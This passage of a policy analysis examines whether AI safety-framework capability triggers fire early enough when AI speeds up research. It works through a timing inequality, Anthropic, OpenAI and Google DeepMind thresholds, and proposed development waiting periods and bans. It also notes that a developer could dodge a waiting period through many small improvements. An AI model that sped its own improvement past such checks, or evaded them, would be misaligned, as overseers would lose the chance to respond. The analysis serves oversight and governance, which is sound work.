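The share of AI research that AI has automated is even harder to define, because it could be counted in tasks, hours or important decisions, and half of each is a different amount of work. Sarma and colleagues say AI companies are best placed to measure this share and should agree on a method. The share may also be a late signal, since AI seems to have sped up progress at Anthropic while researchers there still used it mainly as an assistant.

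### Whether a trigger can fire early enough

A trigger protects people only if it leaves time to respond. Suppose that at the normal pace G months pass between the moment a model reaches the trigger and the moment it becomes dangerous. If progress is k times as fast, testing finds the trigger T months late and the safeguards take S months to build, then the safeguards are ready in time only if

G / k ≥ T + S

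Anthropic's 2023 policy aimed to set tests that would give a warning while effective computing power still had to grow at least sixfold to reach the dangerous level. In the OECD's sources, the computing power used for training grows fourfold a year, and better algorithms halve the amount needed every eight months. At those rates, effective computing power grows about elevenfold a year, so a sixfold increase takes about nine months. A test that comes three months late leaves six months to build safeguards. The same delay leaves six weeks if progress is twice as fast, and no time if it is three times as fast. A single large training run could use up the margin sooner.

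OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to judging its safeguards good enough for release. That suggests S can be short, but OpenAI was building on years of work on cyber safeguards and had been tightening its security since July. Safeguards against a threat without such a history would probably take longer.

Another of OpenAI's thresholds is almost certain to trigger late. The framework counts a model as Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the second test a lagging indicator. If "several" means four, the company would make 20 months of progress at the 2024 rate before it had to halt under that test.

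Developers can set the trigger lower. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies safeguards before a model reaches its critical capability levels, and in April 2026 it added a further tier called Tracked Capability Levels. A lower trigger makes G longer but produces more false alarms, and a company that has paused for several of them may start to ignore the next. Developers can also build the safeguards before any trigger fires. This reduces S to almost nothing, but they pay for protection they may never need and have to guess what a future model will be able to do.

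The remaining option is to keep k low. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would do this by making developers wait before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Mynavi News reports that the wait would be about 60 to 90 days and that regulators could extend it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which it may use a new model for safety and security research if it has found the model safe to use internally. A 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, however fast the AI worked, but a 14-day wait would allow 26, so it would hardly slow anyone down at today's pace.

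Amodei still opposes a full pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that safety experts object that his proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar has called for a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would not depend on detecting danger in time, but someone would still have to define which systems it covered and test for them. The waiting period has a similar weakness, because a developer could make many small improvements, none large enough to trigger it. Regulators would therefore need to follow training results as they came in.
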